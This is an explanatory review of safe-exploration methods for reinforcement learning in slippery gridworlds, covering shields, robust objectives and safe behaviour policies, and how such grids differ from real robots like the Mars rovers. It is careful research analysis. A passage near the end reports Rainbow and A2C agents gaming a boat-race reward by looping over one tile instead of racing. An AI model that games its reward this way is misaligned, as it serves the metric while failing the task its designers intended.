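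Klima and colleagues trained agents on the cliff without slips, then tested them against an adversary that controlled between 0.1% and 20% of moves. Their methods did well, but in part of that range they only matched SARSA or Expected SARSA. The researchers attribute this to the board having few safe routes.

The advantage was clearer in a grid with puddles, where two agents jointly steered one robot. At ρ = 0.01, the new method learned a 6-move path, as long as Q-learning's but further from the puddles. At ρ = 0.1, it took a safer path of 8 moves. Agents trained with ρ = 0.1 did better than the others in most tests with a different true probability, so the estimate of ρ doesn't have to be exact.

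Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023) also tested the idea on the cliff in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*. They trained one agent with ρ = 0.2 and another with no adversary, then replaced some of each agent's moves with random ones or with steps toward the cliff. The agent trained with ρ = 0.2 earned much more reward overall. Its algorithm learns a model of the board, but the paper also gives a Q-learning version with a weaker guarantee on how many episodes it needs.

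This objective can make an agent too cautious, because no adversary chooses real slips. Suppose an agent expects an adversary to take over on 10% of moves along the cliff. One row above the edge, two consecutive adversarial moves are enough to cause a fall, and the probability of this is about 1% per step. Over the whole crossing, that risk lowers the expected return more than the two extra moves needed to use the top row. The agent therefore takes the top row, even though the lower row is completely safe with ordinary sideways slips.

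A large ρ can stop the agent from making progress. On open floor, an adversary that always steps away from the goal reduces the agent's average speed toward it to 1 − 2ρ cells per move, which is 0 at ρ = 1/2. In default FrozenLake, the agent slips on two moves in three, so setting ρ equal to the slip probability would make the task look hopeless.

On FrozenLake, planning for an adversary can also make the agent less willing to wait. The top row is safe only because "up" never slips downwards, but an adversary could replace "up" with "down" and eventually push a waiting agent into a hole. Without discounting, the robust agent should therefore try for the goal however large the penalty is, even though the real environment has no adversary and the top row is the only safe place on the board.

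### The first falls still happen

All of these methods change which policy the agent eventually learns. At the start of training, the agent doesn't know where the holes are, and κ, ω and ρ don't provide that information. An agent that moves at random on default FrozenLake falls into a hole in almost every episode.

A hole penalty lets the agent learn from falls before its first success, because a fall lowers the estimated value of the chosen action and makes the agent less likely to repeat it in that cell. But the table keeps a separate estimate for each action in each cell, and 25 of the 44 combinations on FrozenLake can lead straight into a hole. Falling after choosing "down" in cell 1 doesn't change the estimate for "left" there, although choosing "left" can also make the agent slip into that hole.

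The penalty can also teach the agent to stop exploring before it has ever reached the goal. This may be why the PPO agent in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* stayed near the start.

Geibel and Wysotzki's algorithm first looks for the lowest-risk policy, but it has to estimate risk from experience, including falls. The limit ω applies to the policy it is looking for, not to the moves it makes while learning. Klima and colleagues' agents earned more than the standard ones over the first 100 training episodes, so assuming an adversary can help early on, but the agent still doesn't start out knowing where the cliff is. Liu and colleagues' training method carries out the adversary's moves, so it may even cause extra accidents, which are harmless in a simulator but could do damage with a real machine.

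To avoid even the first fall, the agent needs some information about the hazards before it meets them, or a shield that has that information and can block its moves.

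## Can the agent be kept safe while it is still learning?

An agent that learns only from its own falls has to fall before it can learn to avoid holes. Two boards can look the same to the agent but differ in one cell, which is ice on the first and a hole on the second. The agent's experience is the same on both boards until it enters that cell, so it can either avoid the cell on both, which may cut it off from the goal, or enter it on both and fall on the second.

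Slips add another difficulty because an agent can take a dangerous action many times without falling. If an action has a 3% chance of making the agent slip into a hole, about one in five agents that try it 50 times will never fall.

The island grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds* was an early test of whether an agent can stay safe while learning. Touching the water breaks the robot and ends the episode, and the agent is supposed to stay dry even during training. Leike and colleagues point out that standard exploration relies on random moves, which can't guarantee safety. One of the two algorithms they tested, Rainbow, began with completely random moves and reduced its exploration rate to 1% over 900,000 of its million training steps.

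Leike and colleagues listed several possible remedies, including staying close to human demonstrations, building the constraint into training, and adding a fail-safe policy that overrides the agent near danger. Each gives the agent information it would otherwise have to learn by falling. Later methods differ mainly in what information they use and how much they need.

### Seeing hazards from two cells away

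*Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* introduces Cautious RL, which adds a guard to ordinary Q-learning. The agent can see which cells within two moves are hazards. It also starts with a belief about its own movement, namely that every move goes where it aims. On a slippery grid this belief is wrong, and the agent corrects it as it learns. At each step, it does the following:

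1. It estimates where each action leads by counting past outcomes. The first outcome counts twice, so if an action works on the first try and slips on the second, the estimates are 2/3 and 1/3.
2. It looks a few moves ahead and gives each action a danger score between 0 and 1.
3. It rules out every action with a score of 0.82 or more. On its first visit to a cell, it considers only the action with the lowest score. It considers more of them as it gets to know the cell.
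4. Among the remaining actions, it picks the one with the best balance of Q-value and danger score.
5. It makes the move, then updates its counts and its Q-table. The Q-learning update itself is the usual one.

The danger score is

U(s, a) = 1 − Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · u(s′), summed over all cells s′

where P̂ is the agent's current estimate of the transition probabilities. The term u(s′) is the probability of staying out of hazards for the next few moves if the agent makes the most dangerous choices available from s′. The look-ahead covers two moves in an unfamiliar cell and one in a familiar cell.

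Because of this pessimistic assumption, the score is much higher than the real risk. Take an agent walking along the edge of a long hazard on a grid where 85% of moves go as intended and the other 15% end in a random cell among the current one and its four neighbours. Each of those five cells then gets an extra 3%, so the real risk of falling is 3% per move. Even if the agent knows these probabilities exactly, a one-move look-ahead gives walking along the edge a score of

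0.88 · 0.88 + 0.06 · 0.88 + 0.03 ≈ 0.86

The first two terms cover the cases where the agent is still on the edge after the move and then deliberately steps into the hazard. A threshold of 0.82 therefore rules out walking along the edge, while 0.9 would permit it. The researchers chose 0.82 to be close to the grid's 85% reliability, and they advise setting the threshold conservatively when the environment is unknown.

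In the test, the agent had to cross a bridge between unsafe cells to reach its target on a slippery 20×20 grid. Over 500 learning episodes, ordinary Q-learning ended in an unsafe cell 36.48% of the time, while the guarded agent never did. The guarded agent also converged faster, after 170 episodes instead of 500.

The unguarded agent might have failed less often with a lower learning rate. Both agents used a rate of 0.85, at which a single unlucky slip can wipe out most of what an agent has learned about an action.

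### What the zero depends on

The guarded agent reached its target in every episode, so it must have crossed the bridge every time. The width of the bridge determines whether a perfect record is plausible. The researchers don't state the width in words, but they say they chose the two-cell viewing distance to be close to the "bridge gap".

For comparison, suppose the bridge is five cells long, slips are as above, and the agent keeps to the middle as well as it can:

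| Width of the bridge | Chance of falling per crossing | Chance of 500 crossings without a fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cell | 29% | Practically none |
| 2 cells | 16% | Practically none |
| 3 cells | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 5 cells | 0.04% | 82% |

No guard could have produced the clean record on a five-cell bridge one or two cells wide, because every cell there touches a hazard and every action carries some risk. On a bridge three cells wide, the chance of a clean record is just 14%, even if we count only the 170 episodes before convergence.

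A wide or very short bridge would explain why none of the 500 crossings failed, but such a bridge wouldn't be very dangerous for an agent that keeps to the middle. The researchers describe the crossing as high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with that record. The most likely explanation is that the guard kept the agent away from the edges, as intended, and the bridge was wide enough for that to work.

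Unlike the unguarded agent, the guard could also detect hazards before touching them and had a rough model of how its moves worked. Without advance detection, it could not have scored any action as dangerous until after a fall.

Cautious RL did less well in a second experiment, a version of Pacman with more than 80,000 states. The ghosts chase the player 90% of the time and otherwise move at random. The guard reduced the share of games the agent lost from 52.69% to 10.77%.

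The threshold can also affect what the agent ends up learning. The researchers built another slippery grid with two ways to complete the task and found that the guard could change the result when the safest way was not the best one. A guard that never fully relaxes can rule out the optimal policy.

### What a shield allows

The guard in Cautious RL is a kind of shield. Some shields remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and others replace an unsafe choice afterwards. Tappler and colleagues use the first kind, with a relative threshold. Write v(s, a) for the highest probability of staying out of hazards over the next two moves if the agent starts with action a. Their shield blocks a if

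v(s, a) < 0.95 · max v(s, b), with the maximum over all actions b

Because the shield compares each action with the best one available, it always leaves the agent at least one action. A shield that required every action to be at least 95% safe would leave the agent no allowed action in cell 6 of FrozenLake, where even the best action leads into a hole a third of the time. The relative rule allows "left" and "right" there and blocks "up" and "down", which are twice as likely to do so.

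If its model of the slips is correct, such a shield can determine most of the agent's policy in FrozenLake. In cell 4, for example, "left" is safe for two moves and every other action has a one-in-three chance of ending in a hole, so the shield allows only "left". In cell 2, it allows only "up", because each of the other actions might take the agent to cell 6. Across the whole board, the shield leaves the agent a real choice only in the start cell and in cell 14, beside the goal. In every other cell, it allows exactly the actions the best policy takes.

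An agent behind this shield could therefore do well before it had learned anything. The table gives the chance of reaching the goal, with no step limit, for an agent that picks at random among its allowed actions:

| Shield | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| Built from a model without slips | 1.4% |
| Built from a model with the correct slips | 70% |

The second row comes from a shield that blocks the nine moves aimed directly at a hole. On default ice, this barely helps. Beside a single hole, it reduces a random agent's chance of falling on the next move from 25% to 22%. In cell 6, it raises that chance from 50% to 67%, because it blocks "left" and "right", and the two remaining actions are more likely to end in a hole.

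The model behind a shield has to represent the slips roughly correctly. It doesn't need to include the goal, so the agent still has something to learn. Even with the correct shield, a random agent falls in 30% of episodes, partly because some risk on this board is unavoidable.

The threshold applies to each decision separately, so it doesn't limit the risk of a whole episode. Suppose each move beside a pit has a 4% chance of making the agent fall in, and the agent could always step away to safety. Each move along the pit then has a two-move safety value of 0.96, so the shield allows it. Over 20 such moves, the agent would have a 56% chance of falling.

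### Learning the shield from falls

Tappler and colleagues don't give their agents a model of the slips. Their method builds one during training, in rounds of 1,000 episodes:

1. The agent trains with the current shield. In the first round, the shield allows everything.
2. A program reduces each recorded episode to what matters for safety, which is the type of terrain the agent was on and which neighbouring cells were pits.
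3. An algorithm called IOALERGIA turns these records into a small MDP. It starts with a tree of everything that happened and merges points from which the future looks statistically the same.
4. Another program computes a new shield from that MDP, and the next round begins.

During training, the shield treats any action the agent has never tried in a given situation as harmless, because otherwise it would block all exploration. For use after training, Tappler and colleagues suggest treating untried actions as violations.

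The experiments tested the method on three families of slippery grids, with eight sizes in each. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the goal and lost half a point for each step. Entering a pit lost it 100 points and ended the episode. Each experiment had 30 runs of 30,000 training episodes.

The shields made almost no difference on the three smallest zigzag grids, where the direct route runs over slippery tiles beside pits. They helped from the fourth size up. On the fourth grid, shielded agents took about 7,000 episodes to first reach the goal, and unshielded agents took roughly twice as many. On the two largest zigzag grids, unshielded agents still weren't reaching the goal consistently when training ended.

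The results were similar on the wall grids, where agents have to find their way around walls and pits. On the largest one, shielded agents reached the goal consistently in all 30 runs after about 18,000 episodes. Unshielded agents had not managed this after 30,000 episodes.

Grid size affects how much the learned model helps, because the model can represent different cells as the same state. If two cells have the same terrain and a pit on the right, the shield can learn about both from a fall in one. A Q-table keeps separate estimates for the two cells, so the agent has to fall in both. This advantage disappeared on the smallest wall grids because the learned models had slightly more states than the grids had cells. It grew as the grids became larger than the models.

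On the third family, the slippery shortcuts, shields hardly changed the rewards or the number of violations at any size. Tappler and colleagues suggest that the pits there are further from the best paths. Slips also become rarer with distance from the pits, so an agent that takes a slightly longer route soon finds that it earns more. The agents learned to avoid the pits without help, so the shields had few violations to prevent.

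The learned shields had drawbacks too. Once unshielded agents on the fourth zigzag grid began to reach the goal, they improved faster than the shielded ones. The shielded agents' results also varied more between runs, and on the largest zigzag grid their number of violations still differed widely at the end of training. Some learned models may have left out important dangers. On the wall grids, where slippery tiles are further from the best route, rough estimates of the slips were good enough, and the results varied less.

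A learned shield can shorten the dangerous period of training but can't remove it, because the agents have to fall into pits to build the shield. On the fourth zigzag grid, early policies averaged about −100 points, which means they fell into a pit almost every time. This went on for about 7,000 episodes even with shields, so the agents probably fell thousands of times in training.

### Guarding against every possible slip

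Some shields are meant to guarantee that the agent never enters a hazard. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) proposes one for Dyna-Q, a version of Q-learning that also learns a model of the board and uses it to practise simulated moves. The shield needs a list of every cell that each action could lead to, and a fallback controller that can keep the agent safe starting from any acceptable cell.

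A simple shield blocks an unsafe move only when the agent is about to make it, which keeps the agent safe but can leave it stuck. The predictive shield instead checks whether the agent's greedy policy will be safe for several moves. If it won't be, the program copies the relevant part of the Q-table and trains the copy in simulation, replacing each unsafe simulated move with a safe one. The agent then chooses a move using the updated values, and the shield checks that move again before the agent makes it.

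Jin and colleagues tested the predictive shield on 6×6 and 7×7 grids that differed from the ones the agents had trained on. In one, new obstacles blocked the learned route. An agent without a shield walked into an obstacle, and one with the simple shield stopped in front of an obstacle and stayed there. With the shortest look-ahead, the predictive shield left the agent circling near the obstacles. With one more move of look-ahead, the agent found a way around them, on paths averaging 6% longer than the shortest possible. Looking a further move ahead reduced the excess to 5% but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

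The predictive shield protects the agent only after training. During training, the agent moved at random half the time and learned about collisions from a 50-point penalty. Jin and colleagues note that shields of this type can also run during training, but they didn't test that.

They also used grids without slips, where complete safety is much easier to guarantee. Like a worst-case objective, the shield ignores how likely each slip is, so on default FrozenLake it would keep the agent in the top row forever. On any board without a completely safe route, the designer has to accept some risk and decide how much.

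### Learning only from safe behaviour

A different approach is to let a trusted policy do all the exploring. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) trains an agent on experience collected by a behaviour policy, which is assumed to stay within a safe set of cells. The behaviour policy doesn't have to be good at the task, but it has to be random enough to try different safe routes. It can be written by hand or learned from recorded safe episodes.

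An agent that never falls while learning has no data showing that falling is bad, a problem that ordinary exploration doesn't have. On the cliff board, where every step has a reward of −1, the estimated values of the ordinary actions in an edge cell might be −5, −7 and −7. Stepping off the cliff, which the agent has never tried, would still have its starting value of 0, so a greedy policy would choose it.

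To prevent this, Lim and colleagues change the target in Q-learning to

r + γλ · log(Σ π̃(a′ | s′) · e^(Q(s′, a′)/λ)), summed over all actions a′

where π̃ is the behaviour policy with a small amount of probability added to every action. The formula is a soft average like the one in G-learning, except that it weights the actions by how often the behaviour policy takes them. After training, the agent chooses action a with a probability proportional to π̃(a | s) · e^(Q(s, a)/λ), so it rarely takes actions that the behaviour policy avoids.

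How often the agent takes a dangerous action depends on λ. Suppose that in the cliff example π̃ gives stepping off the cliff a probability of 1% and each of the other actions 33%. At λ = 10, the trained agent steps off about 2% of the time. At λ = 1, it does so 78% of the time, because the gap between 0 and −5 outweighs the low probability. The added term protects the agent only if λ is large enough for the rewards on that board. However, a large λ also keeps the agent close to the behaviour policy, even where that policy is poor.

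Lim and colleagues tested the method on the 4×4 FrozenLake map with five random seeds. They wrote the behaviour policy by hand, giving zero probability to actions leading to holes and higher probability to those on the best paths. Their agent learned a better policy than the one it was copying, and learned it faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning trained on the same behaviour. They report that neither agent visited an unsafe state during training.

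That last result depends on whether the ice was slippery, which Lim and colleagues don't specify. Without slips, an agent can avoid every fall by never making the nine moves that point into a hole. On the default slippery ice, no behaviour policy could have explored the route to the goal without risking a fall, since even the best policy falls in 3/17 of attempts. The phrase "actions leading to holes" also makes most sense without slips, because in cell 6 of the slippery version it would cover every action. Lim and colleagues probably switched slipping off. If so, their experiment shows that the agent can learn from safe data, but not that such data is available on slippery ice.

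FrozenLake is also an easy test of the new target. Falling into a hole is worth 0, which is also the starting value of an untried action, so an agent that never enters a hole already has the right value for doing so. A board with step costs or penalties would test the protection much better.

The behaviour policy alone keeps the agent out of holes during training. In the comparison with ordinary Q-learning, both agents used the same behaviour policy, so they were equally safe while collecting data. The new target affects what the agent learns from that data and how it behaves afterwards. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that in practice this policy may have a small chance of entering an unsafe state.

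They also found that a poor copy of safe behaviour can limit the agent's performance. On a task where the agent balances a pole with a continuous force, the method performed well with a hand-designed controller. When the method had to learn the behaviour policy from recorded data, it became too cautious and scored poorly.

### Starting from one safe action in each cell

A complete safe policy is a demanding requirement for an agent that also has to explore. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) requires less. Its algorithm, RSLUCB-QVI, is given one safe action in every state and the risk of that action. It gradually learns about the other actions while keeping the expected risk of each move below a fixed limit.

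It does this by mixing actions. Suppose the limit is 10%, the known action has a 2% chance of leading to danger, and an untested action might be as bad as certain danger. If the agent takes the untested action with probability p, its worst possible risk is

0.02 · (1 − p) + 1 · p

The agent stays within the limit as long as it takes the new action at most about 8% of the time. Once it has enough evidence that the action's risk is no more than 30%, it can take the action up to 29% of the time. If the evidence shows that the risk is below 10%, it can take the action freely. The real algorithm calculates its upper limits on risk from a statistical model of all the actions together, so trying one action can also provide information about others.

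Amani and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm never exceeds its safety limit during training. They tested it on a 10×10 frozen lake where 90% of moves go as intended and 5% go to each side. The limit was a 0.1 probability of entering a dangerous cell on each move.

The guarantee of "no constraint violation" in this setting limits the expected rate of falls per move, so the agent can still fall. Walking between two holes on this board carries exactly a 10% chance of falling into one, which is the most the rule permits. The agent can also aim straight at a hole one time in nine, provided that its other choice in that cell carries no risk. An agent that was always at the limit would survive 20 moves only 12% of the time.

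The agent also had a lot of help. After each move, it received a noisy reading of how risky the action was, whereas an ordinary agent learns only whether it fell. The reward also guided it toward the goal, because moving in the direction closest to the goal earned 1 point and any other direction earned 0.01. Amani and colleagues also gave it a numerical description of every action, which they had calculated from the grid's true slip probabilities.

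With this help, the agent needed very little training. Each run had 10 episodes of up to 1,000 steps. An earlier method, in which a teacher intervenes to keep the agent out of danger, had a similar success rate but used 10,000 steps per episode.

Requiring a safe action in every state rules out some boards. In cell 6 of default FrozenLake, for example, no action would meet a 10% limit. The designer would have to raise the limit above 1/3 for that cell or keep the agent from ever reaching it, which would also keep the agent from the goal.

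### What each method needs to know

| Method | What it needs before training | Can the agent still fall in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious RL | Sight of hazards two moves away, a first guess at how moves work, a danger threshold | Yes, although it had no falls in 500 episodes on the bridge grid |
| Learned shields (Tappler and colleagues) | A sensor for terrain and neighbouring pits | Yes, and it has to fall before the shield can work |
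| Predictive shield (Jin and colleagues) | Every possible outcome of every action, the hazards, a fallback controller | Yes, because the shield starts only after training |
| Safe-Support Q-learning | A behaviour policy or recorded data that avoids hazards | Only if the behaviour policy isn't as safe as assumed |
| RSLUCB-QVI | A safe action in every state and its risk, a numerical description of every action | Yes, with an expected risk of up to 10% per move in the test |

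These requirements suit different situations. A robot with a camera might see a pit two steps away, as Cautious RL requires, without knowing how slippery the floor is. A factory that already runs a machine safely has a behaviour policy and years of recorded data, but may have no sensor that warns of danger. An engineer who knows a machine's physics well can build a shield in advance. On FrozenLake, such a shield took a random agent from 1.4% to 70%.

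Ranking the methods by how often their agents fell is also misleading because the methods have different requirements. Tappler and colleagues' agents fell far more often than the Cautious RL agent, but they were not given the information that moving toward a pit usually means falling into it. Lim and colleagues made the fairest comparison in this respect, since they gave both of their agents the same safe behaviour to learn from.

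The unguarded agent on the bridge had no such help. A better baseline would be an agent that sees the same hazards and follows a simple rule, such as never stepping next to one when another route is open. If that agent also crossed the bridge 500 times without falling, the two-cell view would explain the absence of falls, and the rest of Cautious RL would have added little to safety on that grid.

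## What do slippery gridworlds capture about real environments, and what do they leave out?

In slippery gridworlds, as in many real control problems, the agent doesn't always move as commanded, some failures are permanent, danger depends on location, and the safest behaviour is often slow.

NASA's Mars rover Spirit ran into the first three in 2009. Its wheels slipped so badly in soft soil that they sank about halfway into the ground, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's status report *Soft Ground Puts Spirit in Danger Despite Gain in Daily Energy* (2009). Ten months after the wheels broke through the surface, NASA announced that the spot would probably be the rover's "final resting place". Safe and unsafe ground were less than the rover's width apart. The Planetary Society's *Highlights from today's Spirit press briefing* explains that the left wheels were inside a slight depression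 full of soft sand and the right wheels were outside it.

Speed and safety conflict in some simulated navigation tasks. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded people steering a robot around hazards to its goal. The people averaged 11 points of reward and never incurred a safety cost. A standard algorithm trained only on the reward averaged 27 points, with a safety cost of 49.

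Gridworlds simplify most other things, and each simplification affects what a safety result means.

### Slips that come in runs

In a standard slippery gridworld, a slip on one move doesn't change the chance of a slip on the next. When the Mars rover Spirit slipped in sand, it became more likely to slip again, because its spinning wheels dug themselves in.

Suppose an agent has to cross a bridge five cells long with lava on both sides. On 10% of moves, a gust of wind pushes it one cell to the right, whatever move it chose. If the bridge is one cell wide, the first gust is fatal. If it is three cells wide, the agent walks up the middle and steps back there after a gust, so it falls only if another gust hits during that step.

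If gusts come in runs, with a 5% chance of a gust after a calm move and a 55% chance after a gust, the average chance is still 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. The table compares this case with independent gusts and with much longer runs, assuming that the first move on the bridge has the average 10% chance of a gust.

| Chance of a gust after a calm move | Chance of a gust after a gust | Falls on a bridge one cell wide | Falls on a bridge three cells wide |
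|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 5% |
| 5% | 55% | 27% | 16% |
| 1% | 91% | 14% | 12% |

When gusts come in runs, the narrow bridge becomes safer and the wide bridge more dangerous. Only the first gust matters on the narrow bridge, and bunching the gusts together leaves longer calm periods. The wide bridge's spare lane protects the agent only from single gusts, so it hardly helps when the runs are very long.

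A designer could therefore measure the average slip rate correctly and still badly underestimate the risk of a fall. If the designer assumed that gusts were independent, they would expect 5% of crossings of the wide bridge to end in a fall, when the true figure might be 16%. A shield built on the same assumption would also underestimate the risk.

If the agent can tell whether its last move slipped, adding that fact to the state makes the board an MDP again, with up to twice as many states. The agent could then wait until a move doesn't slip before stepping onto the bridge. In the middle row of the table, this would raise its chance of crossing the narrow bridge from 73% to 77%.

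Hidden correlations are harder to deal with. *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents with sensor noise that partly carried over from one step to the next. PPO's score for balancing a pole on a cart fell from 500 to 53. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, fell from 8,920 to −42 on HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run. However, this noise affected what the agents observed rather than how they moved. Raising the correlation also made the noise stronger, so it's unclear how much of the drop in scores came from correlation.

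### Slip probabilities that change

Q-learning's convergence theorem assumes that the transition probabilities stay the same, but a real machine's transition probabilities change as it wears out. When the Mars rover Spirit got stuck, only five of its six wheels still turned, so its earliest drives would have been a poor guide to how it moved by then.

An experienced agent can be slow to notice such a change. Suppose it has taken an action 1,000 times with a 1% chance of slipping, and the chance then rises to 20%. If the agent gives all its experience equal weight, its estimate after another 100 tries is about 2.7%. With a fixed learning rate of 0.1, the estimate would be around 20% by then, give or take 9 percentage points. A fixed rate lets the agent adapt to changes in the board, but its estimate keeps fluctuating even when the board stays the same.

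*Q-Learning with Shift-Aware Upper Confidence Bound in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds this problem into a 50-cell gridworld, where the noise level stays at 0.01 for the first 25,000 episodes and then changes. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* instead plans for a range of slip probabilities. A guarantee that covers the whole range still holds if the probability changes within it. But someone has to choose the range, and a broken wheel might push the probability outside it.

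A violation rate therefore means little without the slip probability at which researchers measured it.

### A position the agent has to estimate

A FrozenLake agent observes its exact cell at every step. Ingenuity, NASA's Mars helicopter, had to estimate its motion by tracking features on the ground with a camera. Its engineers designed this system for flat, pebbly terrain, but by its 72nd flight the helicopter was over steep sand ripples with few features to track.

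JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) describes what probably happened next. About 20 seconds after takeoff, the system could no longer find enough features to track. The helicopter came down with too much sideways speed, hit the slope of a ripple and tipped, and all four rotor blades snapped.

A similar error could make the best policy on FrozenLake fail. In cell 8, the best action is "up", which can't lead into a hole. In cell 4, directly above, "up" makes the agent slip into a hole one time in three. An agent in cell 4 that believes it is in cell 8 will take that risk even if it follows the best policy exactly. Proving that a policy is safe in every cell therefore doesn't guarantee safety if the agent can mistake one cell for another.

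### Hazards that nobody has marked

The designer of a gridworld knows where every hazard is. Even when the agent can't see the holes, the program detects each fall, so researchers can count them.

The sand that trapped Spirit lay under a crust, in a small crater invisible to the eye. Scientists could make out the crater in a terrain model based on pictures Spirit had taken before it got stuck, but only after they removed the ground's overall slope from the model. A shield with a map of the known hazards would have let the rover drive into the crater.

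Papadopoulos and Vouros tested whether agents can learn about hazards that nobody has labelled. Their agents received ordinary rewards and 40 recordings of people completing each task safely, but no signal when they acted unsafely. Their method, SafeQIL, learns to recognise states that resemble those in the recordings. It penalises unfamiliar states and discourages the agent from valuing them more highly than similar states that people visited.

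In the navigation task described above, Papadopoulos and Vouros found that SafeQIL lowered the safety cost from 49 to 34, while the reward dropped from 27 to 5. People had achieved a cost of 0 with a reward of 11. VICRL, an earlier method that tries to infer the constraints, had a cost of 63. VICRL did much better on a task where the only hazard was crossing a boundary, with a cost of 5 compared with 392 for the algorithm that ignored safety. Simple hazards may be much easier to infer from safe behaviour than scattered obstacles are.

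### No free reset

A FrozenLake agent that falls into a hole restarts at once, undamaged. A random agent needs roughly 72 episodes to succeed for the first time, which would wreck about 70 real robots. Some robots, such as the Mars rover Spirit and the Mars helicopter Ingenuity, have no replacement at all.

Even good methods can need many failures to learn. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) trained a simulated car to cross an intersection without traffic lights. In 2,000 test runs, the car crashed 12 times and left the road twice. During training, it had crashed or left the road 1,123 times. The test result alone would greatly understate the danger of learning to drive this way on a real road.

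Gridworlds also tend to treat failure as all or nothing. After its crash, Ingenuity could no longer fly but still sent weather data about once a week. When Spirit got stuck, NASA planned further research with it from where it was. A count of violations would treat these failures the same as the complete loss of a machine.

### Too many states to check

On a small grid, researchers can compute the best policy and test an agent from every cell. Both quickly become impossible when a machine has to deal with several objects.

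In one test in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a robot arm had to push its way past cans on a table. If the arm and each of three cans could be in any of 2,500 positions, there would be 2,500⁴ combinations, or about 39 trillion. An agent will never visit most of them, so it has to guess how dangerous they are from the few it has seen.

Some guarantees apply only when the number of states is finite. *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (Lin, Moothedath and Borkar, 2026) proposes a form of Q-learning with two controllers, one for the task and one for emergencies. On a bridge one cell wide, the chance of surviving n moves is qⁿ, where q is the chance of surviving one move. Under a fixed policy on a more general board, it shrinks roughly like Λⁿ, where Λ is between 0 and 1. The emergency controller learns to make Λ as large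 as possible, even if the task controller makes the worst possible choices.

If every safe state has an emergency action that is certain to keep the agent safe, Λ can reach 1. Lin and colleagues prove that, in this case, the policy their method converges to never enters an unsafe state. The guarantee doesn't cover exploration or a policy taken from a finite training run. The proof also assumes finitely many states, but in CarGoal, one of their two tests, a simulated car moves continuously. The guarantee doesn't apply to default FrozenLake either, because no action in cell 6 is certain to be safe.

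### No momentum

An agent on a grid can stop or reverse on its next move, but the safety of a moving machine depends on its speed as well as its position. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity, for example, couldn't stop or reverse instantly, and its speed at touchdown mattered as much as where it landed.

Suppose a robot that can't steer is travelling at four cells per move and can reduce its speed by at most one cell per move each time. It will cover another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells before it stops, so it can't avoid a hazard six cells straight ahead. A shield that checks only two moves ahead would classify the robot as safe, because the robot covers only five cells in those moves, and would detect the hazard only when it was too late to brake.

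A grid agent also jumps from one cell to the next, so nothing can happen to it in between. Shinde and colleagues account for the space between steps by planning with a stricter danger limit. If danger can change by at most L per unit of distance and the longest step is d, the danger during a step can exceed the danger at both ends by up to Ld/2. With a limit of 4, L = 2 and a longest step of 0.5, the planner has to keep the danger at each stopping point below 3.5.

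### Robustness and specification

Slippery gridworlds usually assume that the reward is correct. Leike and colleagues make this assumption explicit by giving each grid two scores. The agent sees the reward but not the performance function, which measures what the designers want. If the two are the same, the grid poses a robustness problem, in which the reward is correct but something makes it hard to earn. If they differ, it poses a specification problem, in which the reward is wrong.

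"AI Safety Gridworlds" includes a boat race as one of its specification problems. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and the designers want it to complete laps. It can earn just as much by moving back and forth over one arrow. Rainbow and A2C, the two algorithms tested, both learned to do this instead of going around the track.

Slips pose a robustness problem. Falling usually reduces reward, so an agent that learns to earn more reward also tends to cope better with slips. Leike and colleagues point out that specification problems don't correct themselves in this way, because the agent has no incentive to fix a faulty reward. An agent could therefore do very well on slippery grids and still exploit a faulty reward.

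The correction isn't complete for robustness problems either, since Q-learning keeps falling off the cliff during training even though the reward is right.

FrozenLake can also become a specification problem if the designer thinks a fall is more than 4.67 times as bad as reaching the goal is good. The agent should then stay in the top row, but the default reward still favours crossing.

### When the bridge moves by one cell

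Leike and colleagues also tested a form of robustness unrelated to slips. In their lava world, where moves are reliable, an agent learns to cross a bridge over lava and then has to cross on a version of the map where the bridge is one cell higher or lower.

After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged −72.5 points on the changed maps and A2C averaged −78.5. Agents earn 50 points for reaching the goal and lose 1 per step for up to 100 steps, so even the slowest success would score −50. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

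These agents could see the change, because their input included the contents of every cell. But they had trained on only one map, where they could succeed by memorising a route. Leike and colleagues avoided training them on many maps because that would have made the test much easier. They suggest that an agent could either learn to sense the lava and steer around it, or keep as far from the lava as possible during training so that a small change wouldn't matter.

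Slips during training might encourage an agent to keep its distance from lava, because they make the cells beside it dangerous, but they wouldn't teach the agent to look for a bridge that has moved. Success on one slippery map is therefore poor evidence that an agent can cope with another, even if the slip probabilities are the same.

### From grids to continuous motion

Shinde and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence on whether results carry over, because they tested the same basic idea on a grid, in continuous space and with a robot arm. Their method, S.S. Explorer, starts from a known safe area and extends it using sensor readings of how dangerous each visited place is. It estimates the danger of nearby places and how uncertain each estimate is. On the grid, it adds a cell only if three conditions hold:

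- The cell is safe even by a cautious estimate.
- Slips on the way there can't take the robot outside the cells that meet the other two conditions.
- The robot can always get back to the known safe area, whatever slips occur.

The grid was far more slippery than most. The robot moved as intended with probability 0.35 and otherwise went to one of the two neighbouring diagonals. For comparison, the researchers used an earlier method that explores cautiously but ignores slips. They modified it so that it checks the intended destination before each move.

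| Test | Method | Reached the goal safely | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 trials | Ignores slips | 35% | 65% |
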